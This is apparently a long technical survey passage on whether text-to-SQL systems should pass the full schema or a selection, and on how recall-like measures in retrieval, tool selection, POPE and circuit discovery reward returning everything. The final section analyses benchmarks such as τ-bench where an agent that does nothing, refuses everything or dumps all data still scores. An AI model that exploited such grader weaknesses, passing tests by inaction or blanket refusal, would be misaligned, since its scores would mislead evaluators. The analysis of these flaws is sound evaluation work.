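Giving a model the whole schema may produce better SQL than giving it a selection. That depends on how badly irrelevant columns mislead the model and how often the selector drops a column that the query needs. Recall can't show whether a system selected anything, but this is a fault in the measure and doesn't imply that systems should select.

### What a selector must gain to break even

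Compare a selector with the full-schema baseline, which passes on every table and column. Let *s* be the selector's strict recall. On the questions where it keeps the whole gold set, the shorter schema may raise accuracy by *G* points. On the others, the missing columns lower it by *L* points. Overall:

change in accuracy = s × G − (1 − s) × L

Suppose omitting a gold column lowers accuracy on a question by 40 points. To break even, a selector with 77% strict recall has to raise accuracy on the other questions by about 12 points, while one with 93% strict recall has to raise it by only 3. A model easily confused by irrelevant columns might gain that much, but one that ignores them has almost nothing to gain, so even a few omissions make the selector harmful.

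### The case against selecting, in 2024

Maamari and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off on 147 BIRD development questions with twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. These models are now far behind the best, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave each model every required column and added irrelevant ones at random, up to 99% of the total. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant share rose. The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 14 points with no irrelevant columns to about 28 points at 99%, because the models that wrote better SQL lost less accuracy. The test may overstate their resilience, because when a database had too few columns, the researchers borrowed some from other databases. Columns on an unrelated subject are easy to ignore, such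 as one about hockey when the question is about schools.

The second experiment used four real selectors, so required columns could go missing:

| Selection | Strict recall | Irrelevant share of returned columns |
|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 100% | 94.62% |
| Column by column, with keyword matching | 90.36% | 82.08% |
| Column by column | 88.77% | 67.23% |
| Tables then columns, with keyword matching | 83.00% | 19.85% |
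| Tables then columns | 77.44% | 9.79% |

The selectors reduced accuracy for stronger models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, but improved it for weaker ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x22B. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy hardly changed.

Finally, the researchers added two of the selectors to a fuller system that also expanded the column descriptions, generated several queries and corrected errors. Selection lowered the accuracy of all three models they tried:

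| Schema passed on | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 67.35% | 60.54% | 59.18% |
| Tables then columns | 62.58% | 55.78% | 56.46% |
| Column by column | 55.78% | 55.10% | 54.42% |

Missing columns, which Maamari and colleagues blame for the loss, can't be the whole explanation. The column-by-column selector kept the full gold set on 11% more of the questions than the table-first selector, yet it did worse with every model. The difference was ten questions for GPT-4o and only one and three for the other two models, so it may be partly chance.

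The version with GPT-4o and the full schema ranked first on BIRD at the time, with 71.83%. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on schemas that contained every required column and a random number of irrelevant ones. This trained it to ignore irrelevant columns but not to handle missing ones, which could explain why the selectors lowered its accuracy so much. Their conclusion that strong models no longer need schema linking applies only to schemas that fit in the context window.

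### Evidence that selection still helped

Nahid and colleagues found the opposite on all 1,534 BIRD development questions. Each of their four models did better with a selected schema than with the full one:

| Model | Full schema | Selected schema | Gold set only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.70% | 51.11% | 56.84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.09% | 57.86% | 60.69% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 53.80% | 56.80% | 63.82% |
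| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.13% | 40.16% | 48.44% |

The gains for the first two models are probably overstated. The paper's breakdown of scores by difficulty implies totals of about 49.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 56.0% for Gemini with the selected schema, which would make the gains about 4 points each instead of 5.41 and 5.77.

Judging by the gold-set column, a perfect selector could add 9 to 11 points for these models. That estimate is generous, because a list of exactly the columns in the reference query also gives the model a hint about how to write the query.

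The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Nahid and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models and had a better selector. With GPT-4o-mini, their selector had 90.60% recall, and only 25.29% of the columns it returned were irrelevant. None of the four selectors from 2024 came close to that combination, although it is unclear whether the 90.60% is strict recall.

Researchers still disagree. *CHS-SQL* (2026) treats it as established that removing irrelevant schema information helps, but Beskorovainyi found no significant benefit for any model on BIRD.

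### Eight systems with the same SQL generator

Zheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison, passing the selections of their own EviLink and seven rival systems to the same SQL generator. For BIRD, the generator was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. It wrote three queries per question, revised any that failed to run, and chose one by voting on the results.

| System | Strict recall | Precision | Execution accuracy | Tokens for linking | Tokens for writing SQL |
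|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLink | 98.89% | 11.39% | 65.51% | 51,810 | 7,500 |
| LinkAlign | 95.11% | 10.68% | 64.54% | 8,090 | 9,070 |
| EviLink | 93.22% | 51.58% | 66.23% | 25,680 | 2,830 |
| APEX-SQL | 90.94% | 41.97% | 65.78% | 50,950 | 2,900 |
| RSL-SQL | 89.90% | 44.32% | 65.45% | 6,130 | 2,800 |
| DSR-SQL | 79.40% | 47.19% | 64.21% | 40,010 | 2,990 |
| TA-SQL | 73.73% | 81.91% | 62.84% | 3,380 | 2,270 |
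| ReFoRCE | 20.01% | 71.87% | 29.34% | 7,290 | 4,180 |

The top six systems are within about two points of each other in accuracy, although their strict recall ranges from 79% to 99%. Out of 1,534 questions, EviLink answered 11 more correctly than AutoLink and 7 more than APEX-SQL, and these differences are too small to establish a ranking.

TA-SQL has a model draft a query and keeps only the tables and columns in the draft. It dropped at least one gold column on 403 questions, compared with 17 for AutoLink, yet it led to only 41 fewer correct answers than AutoLink. Either many of the dropped columns weren't essential, or the generator would have failed those questions anyway, or TA-SQL's cleaner selections made up for the omissions by helping on other questions.

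The table has no row for the full schema, so it doesn't show whether selecting columns was worthwhile. AutoLink comes closest, since it returned roughly half of the typical schema. Its accuracy was within a point of the best, which suggests that irrelevant columns reduce this generator's accuracy very little on databases of BIRD's size.

On the much larger databases of Spider 2.0-Snow, Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to write the SQL for the 517 tasks with gold sets:

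| System | Strict recall | Precision | Execution accuracy | Tokens for linking | Tokens for writing SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviLink | 93.04% | 26.04% | 39.07% | 116,550 | 50,170 |
| APEX-SQL | 80.85% | 47.50% | 38.49% | 580,800 | 45,530 |
| RSL-SQL | 79.50% | 24.71% | 36.75% | 240,340 | 52,410 |
| AutoLink | 73.11% | 8.00% | 32.88% | 77,930 | 65,820 |
| DSR-SQL | 72.92% | 21.95% | 33.08% | 281,080 | 56,080 |
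| LinkAlign | 63.44% | 10.04% | 30.75% | 79,370 | 72,400 |
| TA-SQL | 42.94% | 70.02% | 30.37% | 157,410 | 40,330 |
| ReFoRCE | 40.43% | 50.01% | 32.69% | 422,470 | 52,640 |

Here the three systems with the highest strict recall also had the highest accuracy, in the same order, but overall strict recall predicted accuracy only loosely. EviLink's strict recall was 12 points higher than APEX-SQL's, but it answered only three more questions correctly. ReFoRCE answered ten more correctly than LinkAlign, though its strict recall was 23 points lower.

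These accuracies shouldn't be compared with figures from other papers. According to *APEX-SQL*, the organisers of Spider 2.0 have made its scoring script more lenient, and DSR-SQL's score on Spider 2.0-Snow is 35.28% under the original script and 52.83% under the new one.

### How reliable are the re-runs?

Researchers who re-run a rival's system may not get the best out of it, and the published results for AutoLink and LinkAlign vary enormously. All of these are for columns on the full BIRD development set:

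| System | Who ran it | Model | Strict recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLink | *AutoLink* | DeepSeek-V3 | 97.4% | not given |
| AutoLink | *APEX-SQL* | Qwen3-32B | 39.50% | 16.27% |
| AutoLink | Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.89% | 11.39% |
| AutoLink | Song and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 98.44% | 11.69% |
| LinkAlign | Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.11% | 10.68% |
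| LinkAlign | Song and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 68.51% | 87.55% |

*AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for AutoLink that closely match those of Zheng and colleagues, but its results for LinkAlign look like those of a different system. LinkAlign first retrieves a broad set of columns and later narrows it, so the two groups may have scored the output of different stages.

*APEX-SQL* attributes AutoLink's 39.50% to the weaker model. AutoLink starts with the columns that look most similar to the question and relies on a language model to find the rest. In *AutoLink*, similarity search alone reached 35.5% strict recall with about 36 columns, so the weaker model may have added very little.

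Song and colleagues also show that a selector can reach high strict recall without returning half the schema. Their selector, which ranks columns by a model's attention to them, had 98.11% strict recall and 42.34% precision on BIRD. Its strict recall was nearly the same as AutoLink's, and its precision was almost four times as high.

### Does strict recall cap execution accuracy?

Like Maamari and colleagues, *AutoLink* treats strict recall as a cap on execution accuracy, assuming the model doesn't invent columns. It also reports that, on Spider 2.0-Lite, selectors with higher strict recall tended to lead to higher accuracy when paired with the same SQL generator.

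ReFoRCE is a counterexample. On BIRD, it returned the complete gold set for 307 questions, but the generator answered 450 correctly, so at least 143 correct answers came from questions with a missing gold column. If the generator was right on about two-thirds of the 307, its accuracy on the rest was about 20%, which is within the range that Glass and colleagues found for such questions. *APEX-SQL* reports a strict recall of 19.30% for ReFoRCE on the same questions, so the low recall doesn't seem to be a mistake in one re-run.

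Counting tables gives a different result. ReFoRCE returned every gold table on 39.63% of the BIRD questions, above its 29.34% accuracy. A model can guess a missing column's name or do without it, but replacing a whole table is harder.

Strict recall is therefore only a rough guide to how many questions a system can answer, and the actual number can be higher. Glass and colleagues found that some queries succeed through lucky matches or guessed names. Others succeed because the missing column was never necessary.

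### Several correct queries, one gold set

This last explanation is the most important, because it means that the gold set itself can be wrong about what a question needs. Suppose the librarian asks how many members have ever borrowed a book, and the annotator writes:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT members.member_id)
FROM members JOIN loans ON members.member_id = loans.member_id
```

The gold set contains members.member_id and loans.member_id. But the loans table already records who borrowed each book, so this query gives the same answer as long as every loan belongs to a listed member:

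```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member_id) FROM loans
```

A selector that returned only loans.member_id would get 50% recall and zero strict recall, even though that column was all the model needed. A selector that kept extra columns to allow for another valid query would lose precision. *APEX-SQL* defends its own low precision this way, noting that a question that asks to identify something can often be answered with either an ID or a name.

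Zheng and colleagues found cases on Spider 2.0-Snow where EviLink missed a gold column and the scoring script still accepted the answer. In one, the reference query returned the titles of Stack Overflow questions, but the answer didn't need them. In another, the reference query filtered political donations by the type of donor, and the script accepted a generated query that lacked the filter. The second case is less convincing, because the filter may not have changed the result on that database, and two queries can return the same result without meaning the same thing.

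They also compared official reference queries with ones their coding agent wrote for the same tasks. For a question about customer spending, the official query used payment records, while the agent's query added up item prices and freight charges. The two gold sets would contain different tables, so a selector could have perfect recall on one and fail on the other. The researchers caution that some of these pairs may differ in meaning as well as in method.

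Official queries aren't always right either. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the researchers revised 15 of the 110 queries that had passed the initial checks after auditing them further. The 30 tasks left without a gold set may also have been among the hardest.

To check that their own queries hadn't decided the result, they scored the systems again on the 95 tasks whose official queries were unchanged. EviLink again had the highest strict recall, 91.58%, but DSR-SQL rose from fifth place to second, with 89.47%. ReFoRCE answered 36 of these tasks correctly but had complete gold sets on only 34, so it exceeded the supposed cap there too.

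The full schema is the only selection that contains the columns for every possible correct query. This doesn't raise its strict recall, which is measured against only one query per question. A selector with 93% strict recall may be safer than that score suggests if the columns it missed were unnecessary, but nobody can tell from the score whether they were.

### What does it cost to pass too much?

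On BIRD, the SQL generator used about three times as many tokens when it was given selections from systems that returned many irrelevant columns. It used 7,500 tokens per question with AutoLink's selections and 9,070 with LinkAlign's, compared with 2,830 with EviLink's.

But selecting columns also uses tokens, often more than it saves. EviLink used 28,510 tokens per question, 25,680 of them to choose the columns. If AutoLink returned about half the schema, passing the full schema might take around 15,000 tokens at the SQL-writing stage and none for linking. This rough estimate suggests that on small databases, passing everything could use fewer tokens than a careful selector, as well as being simpler. RSL-SQL and TA-SQL use even fewer, at 8,930 and 5,650 tokens in total.

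Some selectors are much more wasteful. Nahid and colleagues estimate that checking BIRD columns one at a time takes 78 model calls, about 339,000 tokens and 47 seconds per question. Their own selector takes six calls, 10,500 tokens and 2.6 seconds.

The full schema of a large database can be too long to pass to a model. Liu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases*, found that the largest group of Spider 2.0-Snow databases needed 2.6 million tokens for the schema, column descriptions and documentation. A model asked to select from this unprocessed text had a strict recall of 0%.

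Similarity search doesn't scale well either. Zheng and colleagues divided the Spider 2.0-Snow tasks into three groups by the number of columns in the database, and strict recall was:

| System | Up to 91 columns | 92 to 505 columns | 506 columns or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviLink | 98.25% | 92.70% | 88.10% |
| RSL-SQL | 83.63% | 80.90% | 73.81% |
| APEX-SQL | 87.72% | 84.83% | 69.64% |
| AutoLink | 99.42% | 87.08% | 31.55% |
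| LinkAlign | 100% | 74.16% | 14.88% |

AutoLink's near-perfect score on the smallest databases, those with 91 or fewer columns, probably required no selection. Its published setting for Spider 2.0-Lite starts by retrieving 100 columns, which would include every column in these databases. If the re-run used the same setting, AutoLink passed the whole schema on all 171 tasks in that group. On the other 346 tasks, its strict recall was about 60%, well below its overall 73.11%.

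*AutoLink* reports a much better result, with strict recall near 90% on databases of more than 3,000 columns, where every competing method fell below 40%. That test used a different model and a different version of the benchmark, so the difference between the two results has no single obvious cause.

The quality of selection affects accuracy on such databases. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects from the schema, fetches data with SQL and analyses it in Python. With GLM-5 doing everything, the system answered 40.04% of Spider 2.0-Snow tasks correctly. When Claude Opus 4.5 did the selecting and GLM-5 did the rest, accuracy rose to 51.74%. Using Claude to select raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy much less, from 40.77% to 43.51%. Selection was also the slowest stage, taking 70.4% of the running time when Claude did everything.

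### When should a system pass everything?

Passing the full schema is sensible when it fits comfortably in the context window, the model is strong and the extra tokens are affordable. The library database, with 40 columns, meets these conditions, as do most databases with a few dozen columns and many with around a hundred. A selector is worth adding to such a database only if it keeps the needed columns almost every time.

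Selection makes more sense when the model is weak, when a system handles so many questions that the extra tokens add up, or when the schema has thousands of columns. But a selector that has to read the whole schema first, as RSL-SQL does, doesn't help when the schema is too large to read.

A system can also choose a middle option between passing everything and trying to find only the gold set. Maamari and colleagues recommend ranking the columns and passing as many as the context window allows. Results in *APEX-SQL* support cutting cautiously. On 120 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks, a first round of pruning reduced the average schema from 3,430 columns to 383 and kept the complete gold set in 97.5% of tasks. A second round reduced it to 57 columns but kept the complete gold set in 77.5% of tasks.

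Another option is to shorten the schema without dropping anything. Large company databases often repeat the same group of columns in many tables, or split one table into hundreds of identical ones by date. Liu and colleagues describe each repeated structure once and refer back to it, and condense the column descriptions and documentation. This reduced the 2.6 million tokens to 34,700. When selecting from the compressed version, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 56.5% strict recall and Claude Opus 4.7 had 63.1%. Both missed a needed column on more than a third of the tasks, so a model given the whole compressed schema might do better than one given either selection.

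Even with a perfect selection of columns, models get many questions wrong. When *APEX-SQL* gave models only the gold columns on the same 120 tasks, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 67.5% correctly after exploring the data and 50.83% without exploring it.

None of these studies compares a full schema with a selected one using the strongest models of late 2026. The 2024 results suggest that better models gain less from selection, and current models handle long inputs far better. That makes the full schema a reasonable default for small databases, and a developer can check this by running the same model on the same questions with each schema.

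## Where else does returning everything score well?

Returning everything scores well on any test that rewards a system for including the right items and doesn't penalise it for including the wrong ones. This happens in document search, tool selection for AI agents, yes/no questions about images, and research on the inner workings of neural networks:

| Task | Measure | Trivial strategy | Its score | What exposes it |
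|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the passages needed to answer a question | Recall | Return the whole collection | 100% | Precision, or the amount of text returned |
| Choose the tools an agent needs | Recall | Leave every tool in the prompt | 100% | The number of tools shown, and whether the agent picks the right one |
| Say whether an object is in an image | Recall | Always answer "yes" | 100% | Accuracy on a balanced test (50%), and the share of "yes" answers |
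| Find the part of a network that produces a behaviour | Faithfulness | Name the whole network | Perfect | The size of the part |

### Documents for question answering

Many systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Researchers often score the retriever by recall at *k*, the share of the relevant passages that appear in its top *k* results. Recall reaches 100% by the time *k* equals the size of the collection, because the retriever then returns every passage.

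The developers of MemPalace, an open-source program that stores and searches a user's conversations with a language model, once reported a score of 100% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) explains that the program got this score because it returned the top 50 results, which was in effect the whole conversation. According to *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), none of LoCoMo's 10 conversations has more than 32 sessions.

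The developers withdrew the figure after an independent researcher published an audit. MemPalace now lists a recall at 10 of 60.3% for its basic search and 88.9% for a hybrid version. Each conversation has only 19 to 32 sessions, so picking ten at random would give an expected recall of 31% to 53%. The basic search beats that by between 8 and 29 points.

Small collections have the same effect when a system has to find tables without knowing which database they are in. *Fine-Grained Table Retrieval Through the Lens of Complex Queries* (Kosiuk, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that BIRD's 11 development databases have only 75 tables in total. With the best of three embedding models, a standard retriever had 90.1% recall at 5 and 98.6% at 25, but 25 tables are a third of the total. On BEAVER, a benchmark of 463 tables built from company data, its recall at 25 was 41.3%.

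Kosiuk and colleagues also passed the results of their own retriever to a model that wrote SQL. On BIRD, raising *k* from 5 to 25 increased the retriever's recall from 83.4% to 97.1%, but execution accuracy changed little, from 66.56% to 66.23%. Passing the full schema gave 66.30%. On BEAVER, the same change in *k* raised accuracy from 21.5% to 29.8%, compared with 27.3% for the full schema. The recall and accuracy figures aren't exactly comparable because the two tests used different models to analyse the questions.

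Some researchers use an even more lenient measure, which counts a search as a success if it returns at least one relevant item. MemPalace's best-known result, 96.6% on another benchmark, was scored this way. Such a measure can reach its maximum while *k* is still much smaller than the collection.

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 11,314 messages from 20 online newsgroups. Every message from the right newsgroup counted as relevant, which gave about 572 relevant messages per query. Two search methods each returned 100 messages, less than 1% of the collection, and both had a success rate of 100%, meaning they found at least one relevant message for every query. But 100 random messages would include about five relevant ones on average, and would include at least one about 99.4% of the time.

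They express a system's advantage over chance in bits, as log₂(observed success / random success). Zero bits means no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles the advantage. At 100 messages, both methods scored 0.01 bits.

Repantis and colleagues then had a language model classify queries using the retrieved messages. When they raised the number of messages from 10 to 100, its accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with the other. Each setting had only 50 queries, so the model gave eight and five fewer correct answers. The score of 0.01 bits doesn't explain these losses either. A perfect search could have returned 100 relevant messages, and it would have earned the same 0.01 bits as a search that returned five relevant messages among 100, though its precision would have been higher.

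### Context recall and the amount of text

Other evaluations measure context recall, which *ManuRAG* (2026) defines as the share of a reference answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The formula doesn't include the amount of text retrieved, so returning the whole collection scores 100% if the collection supports every claim in the answer.

*RAGXplain* (Cohen, Houri and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge context recall and instructs it not to let additional information affect the score, so returning everything can score well. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because the model's ratings already agreed very closely with those of trained annotators (a rank correlation of 0.95). The system does rate the relevance of the retrieved text separately.

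*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) measures the share of the reference passages' words that the retriever returned. It leaves out precision because the short reference passages would make it low for any retriever. Leaving it out is reasonable when every retriever returns the same number of passages of the same length, since none can raise its score by returning more.

Recall figures aren't comparable when systems retrieve different amounts of text. *SpectRAG* (2026) gives this warning about its own overall recall figures and also compares systems at fixed values of *k*. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) reports precision and intersection over union, which is the number of tokens in both the retrieved text and the reference passage divided by the number in either. A retriever that returns all of a 100-token reference passage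 has 100% recall whatever else it returns, but its intersection over union is 20% if it returns 500 tokens in total and 0.2% if it returns 50,000.

Returning a lot of text may also just postpone the selection, because a later step has to cut the text to fit the model's prompt. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) examined questions where the retriever had found all the needed passages. The rate of exactly correct answers was 4.6 times as high when the answer remained after the cut as when it didn't.

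### Tools for agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as functions that send a message or look up a flight. The prompt has to describe each tool the agent may use, so many systems first retrieve a shortlist. Leaving every tool in the prompt gives 100% recall.

Returning everything isn't practical with a very large collection. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) introduced ToolRet, a benchmark with about 7,600 tasks and 43,000 tools. The best retriever at the time scored 33.83 out of 100 on nDCG at 10, which gives more credit for relevant tools near the top of the list.

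Smaller collections do fit in a prompt. *Toollery* (2026) tested a retriever on requests to an in-car assistant, each of which needed two or three tools. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, compared retrievers on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and on MCP-Bench, which uses tools from real servers. The figures for these two are for COLT, the retriever with the highest strict recall on both:

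| Collection | Tools | Tokens to describe them all | Shortlist | Recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-car assistant | 220 | about 35,000 | 10 | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| MCP-Bench | 257 | 59,278 | 16 | 88.7% | 58.3% |
| AppWorld | 456 | 64,874 | 16 | 70.2% | 32.8% |

Passing every tool would raise all six scores to 100%. The retrievers' scores were better than chance, since random shortlists of these lengths would have an expected recall of only 4% to 6%.

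Zhang didn't test an agent with every tool in its prompt, but the number of tokens this would take is easy to estimate. An agent given only the tools it needed took a median of 19 steps on AppWorld tasks. Describing all 456 tools at each step would take about 1.2 million tokens per task, roughly ten times as many as the agent read. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the price of those tokens.

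Retrievers can also drift towards returning everything. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide how many tools to show from the top of a ranked list of 100. Each request had one correct tool. When a weak word-matching method ranked the tools, the program showed an average of 80.7 and included the correct one 96.2% of the time. With a better ranking, it showed an average of 2.3 and included the correct one 73.3% of the time. Random lists of the same lengths would have included the correct tool about 81% and 2% of the time, so the 73.3% result reflects far more skill.

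They also measured whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the correct tool from lists drawn from a collection of 370:

| Tools shown | Correct tool shown | Correct tool picked, if shown | Correct tool shown and picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Longer lists seem to confuse the model, but the third column exaggerates this. It counts only requests for which the correct tool was on the list, and five-tool lists include the correct tool for more of the hard requests. Overall, showing five tools worked best. The model succeeded on about ten more of the 120 requests than when it was shown one tool, but only about two more than with lists that averaged 2.2 tools. The study didn't try showing all 370 tools.

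### Yes/no questions about images

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, which researchers call object hallucination. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which tests for this with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The most common version has 500 images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The absent objects can be chosen at random, common in other images, or often found with what the image shows, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

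On POPE, a model that always answers "yes" is right about all 1,500 objects that are present and wrong about all 1,500 that are absent. Its recall is 100%, and its precision and accuracy are both 50%. Recall counts only the questions about objects that are present, so it doesn't measure the hallucinations that POPE is meant to detect.

Some early models did almost exactly this. In the original tests, LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" more than 95% of the time, so their recall was close to 100% and their accuracy close to 50%. The 2023 paper reported the share of "yes" answers alongside accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which made the problem visible. Its main measure was F1, although always answering "yes" earns an F1 of 67%.

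Later papers don't always report that share. *Beyond Logits* (2026), from November, lists only accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as its measures for a POPE test of over 20,000 questions. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, however, a reader can work it out:

share of "yes" answers = recall − accuracy + 50%

On a test where half the correct answers are "yes", a model with 90% recall and 85% accuracy answers "yes" 55% of the time, while a model with 99% recall and 52% accuracy answers "yes" 97% of the time.

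Two follow-up studies complicate such comparisons. *RePOPE* (2025) examines errors in POPE's labels. Correcting them can upset the test's even split between present and absent objects, and the accuracy of always answering "yes" then changes from 50% to the new share of present objects. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of reading a "yes" or "no" from a model's output. Its audit couldn't confirm which one any of the surveyed papers had used, so two papers' "yes" rates may differ partly because of the scoring.

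### Circuits in neural networks

Some interpretability researchers treat a neural network as a graph of components joined by edges, and search it for a small circuit that produces a particular behaviour on its own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual criteria. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task, and minimal if it is as sparse as possible while remaining faithful.

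To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers disable everything outside it, for example by replacing each component's output with zero or an average, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the circuit is the whole network, there is nothing to disable, so it scores perfectly even though it explains nothing. The proof for recall only partly applies here, because adding a component that works against the behaviour can lower faithfulness. But a circuit that keeps growing eventually includes the whole network and so reaches a perfect score.

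Requiring a circuit to be minimal helps only if the requirement is strict. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out four versions, from weakest to strongest:

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- A locally minimal circuit becomes unfaithful if any single component is removed.
- A subset-minimal circuit becomes unfaithful if any group of components is removed.
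- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit possible.

The whole network can pass the weakest version, quasi-minimality, because the behaviour usually depends on at least one of its components. Likewise, the library's full schema would be quasi-minimal for the question about open loans, because removing loans.returned_on breaks the query. It wouldn't be locally minimal, because removing authors.country doesn't affect the query.

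*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, tests each method's circuits at several sizes and plots faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve, and the other is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Including the whole network affects only the final point, where every method's circuit is perfectly faithful, so a method has to find small, faithful circuits to score well.

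Another approach is to compare a circuit with a random one of the same size, much like comparing a table selector with six random tables. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes this comparison. *MechRL* (2026) reports the number of edges in each circuit and finds that random circuits of the same size were not faithful.

The unit of measurement matters here too. Most studies select components and keep all their outgoing connections, including ones the method didn't identify. This is like choosing a few tables and passing all their columns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that keeping the extra connections can make a circuit look better than it is.

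Faithfulness is unreliable even after controlling for size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task, and the worse circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness.

### When a missed item costs more than an extra one

Low precision can be a sensible choice if missing an item does much more harm than including an unnecessary one. Let *M* be the cost of missing a needed item and *E* the cost of including an unneeded one. A selector that wants to minimise the expected cost should keep an item if its probability of being needed is above:

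E / (E + M)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as an extra item, the selector should keep anything with more than about a 5% chance of being needed. Returning everything is the best choice when even the least likely item is above that threshold. This rule assumes the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error. It can fail when many extra items together overwhelm a model, or when one missing item has already ruined the task.

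In a test of 60 AppWorld tasks, Zhang found that missing tools did far more harm than extra ones. An agent limited to COLT's shortlist of 16 tools succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the list included every necessary tool, but on only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, but the same agent succeeded on 26 of them when it had exactly the tools it needed. The extra tools did no visible harm on the first 21 tasks, since the agent succeeded on 20 of them when it had only the necessary tools.

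This defence works only if a later step can ignore the extra items, as a language model often can with unneeded passages or tools. POPE has no such step, since answering "yes" about an absent object is the error being measured. Circuit discovery has none either, because researchers run the search so that they don't have to understand the whole network.

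## Which tests reward doing nothing or giving one fixed answer?

Some tests give good scores to a system that does nothing, or that gives the same reply to every question. It seems the opposite of a selector that returns everything, but it is equally trivial, because it never has to read its input. There are three causes:

- The expected outcome is the same as inaction. If the right result is that nothing changes, an agent that does nothing achieves it.
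- The score counts only one kind of error. A model that never answers a question makes no false statements, and one that refuses every request never helps anyone do harm.
- The form of an output sways the grader. A tidy report or a cunningly arranged reply then earns credit whatever it contains.

### Tasks where nothing should change

τ-bench is a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent has to follow a written policy and use tools that look up or change records in a database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that a reference solution produces. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain a particular piece of text, such as a number the customer asked for.

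Suppose the library used such an agent. One member has brought back a book and asks the agent to record the return, so the correct final database has a new date in loans.returned_on. Another has lost a book and asks the agent to mark it as returned, which the library's policy forbids, so the correct final database is unchanged. An agent that ignores both members fails the first task and passes the second.

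Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens in τ-bench. They ran one agent that stopped immediately and another that output all the data:

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent that did nothing passed more of the airline tasks than one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and decline. But the task doesn't require any particular text, so any agent that leaves the database unchanged passes, even if it never answers the customer.

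The second agent returns all the data. The grader looks for the required text anywhere in the agent's messages, so this strategy works whenever the answer appears word for word in the database. Few tasks ask for such text, so the agent passed only one more of the 50 airline tasks this way.

Doing nothing looks even better on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the share of tasks an agent passes on all *k* attempts. A do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for any *k*, because its behavior never varies. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each task on each attempt scores 75% when *k* is 1 but 32% when *k* is 4.

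Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that an empty run passed 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues reported 6.0%, which would be about seven tasks, possibly because the two groups used different versions of the task files. Both rates are low because nearly all the retail tasks require a change or a specific answer.

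The grader is strict about those tasks. When Zhang and colleagues altered one database change in a passing run, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer in the agent's message also scored 0. The fault is therefore limited to tasks that require neither a database change nor any text.

It still makes the overall airline score hard to interpret. An agent that scores 54% has passed 27 of the 50 tasks. If these include all 19 that a do-nothing agent passes, the scored agent passed 8 of the other 31, or 26%. If they include none of the 19, it passed 27 of the 31, or 87%. Like the average recall of a selector with many pass-through questions, the score combines two groups of tasks that measure different things.

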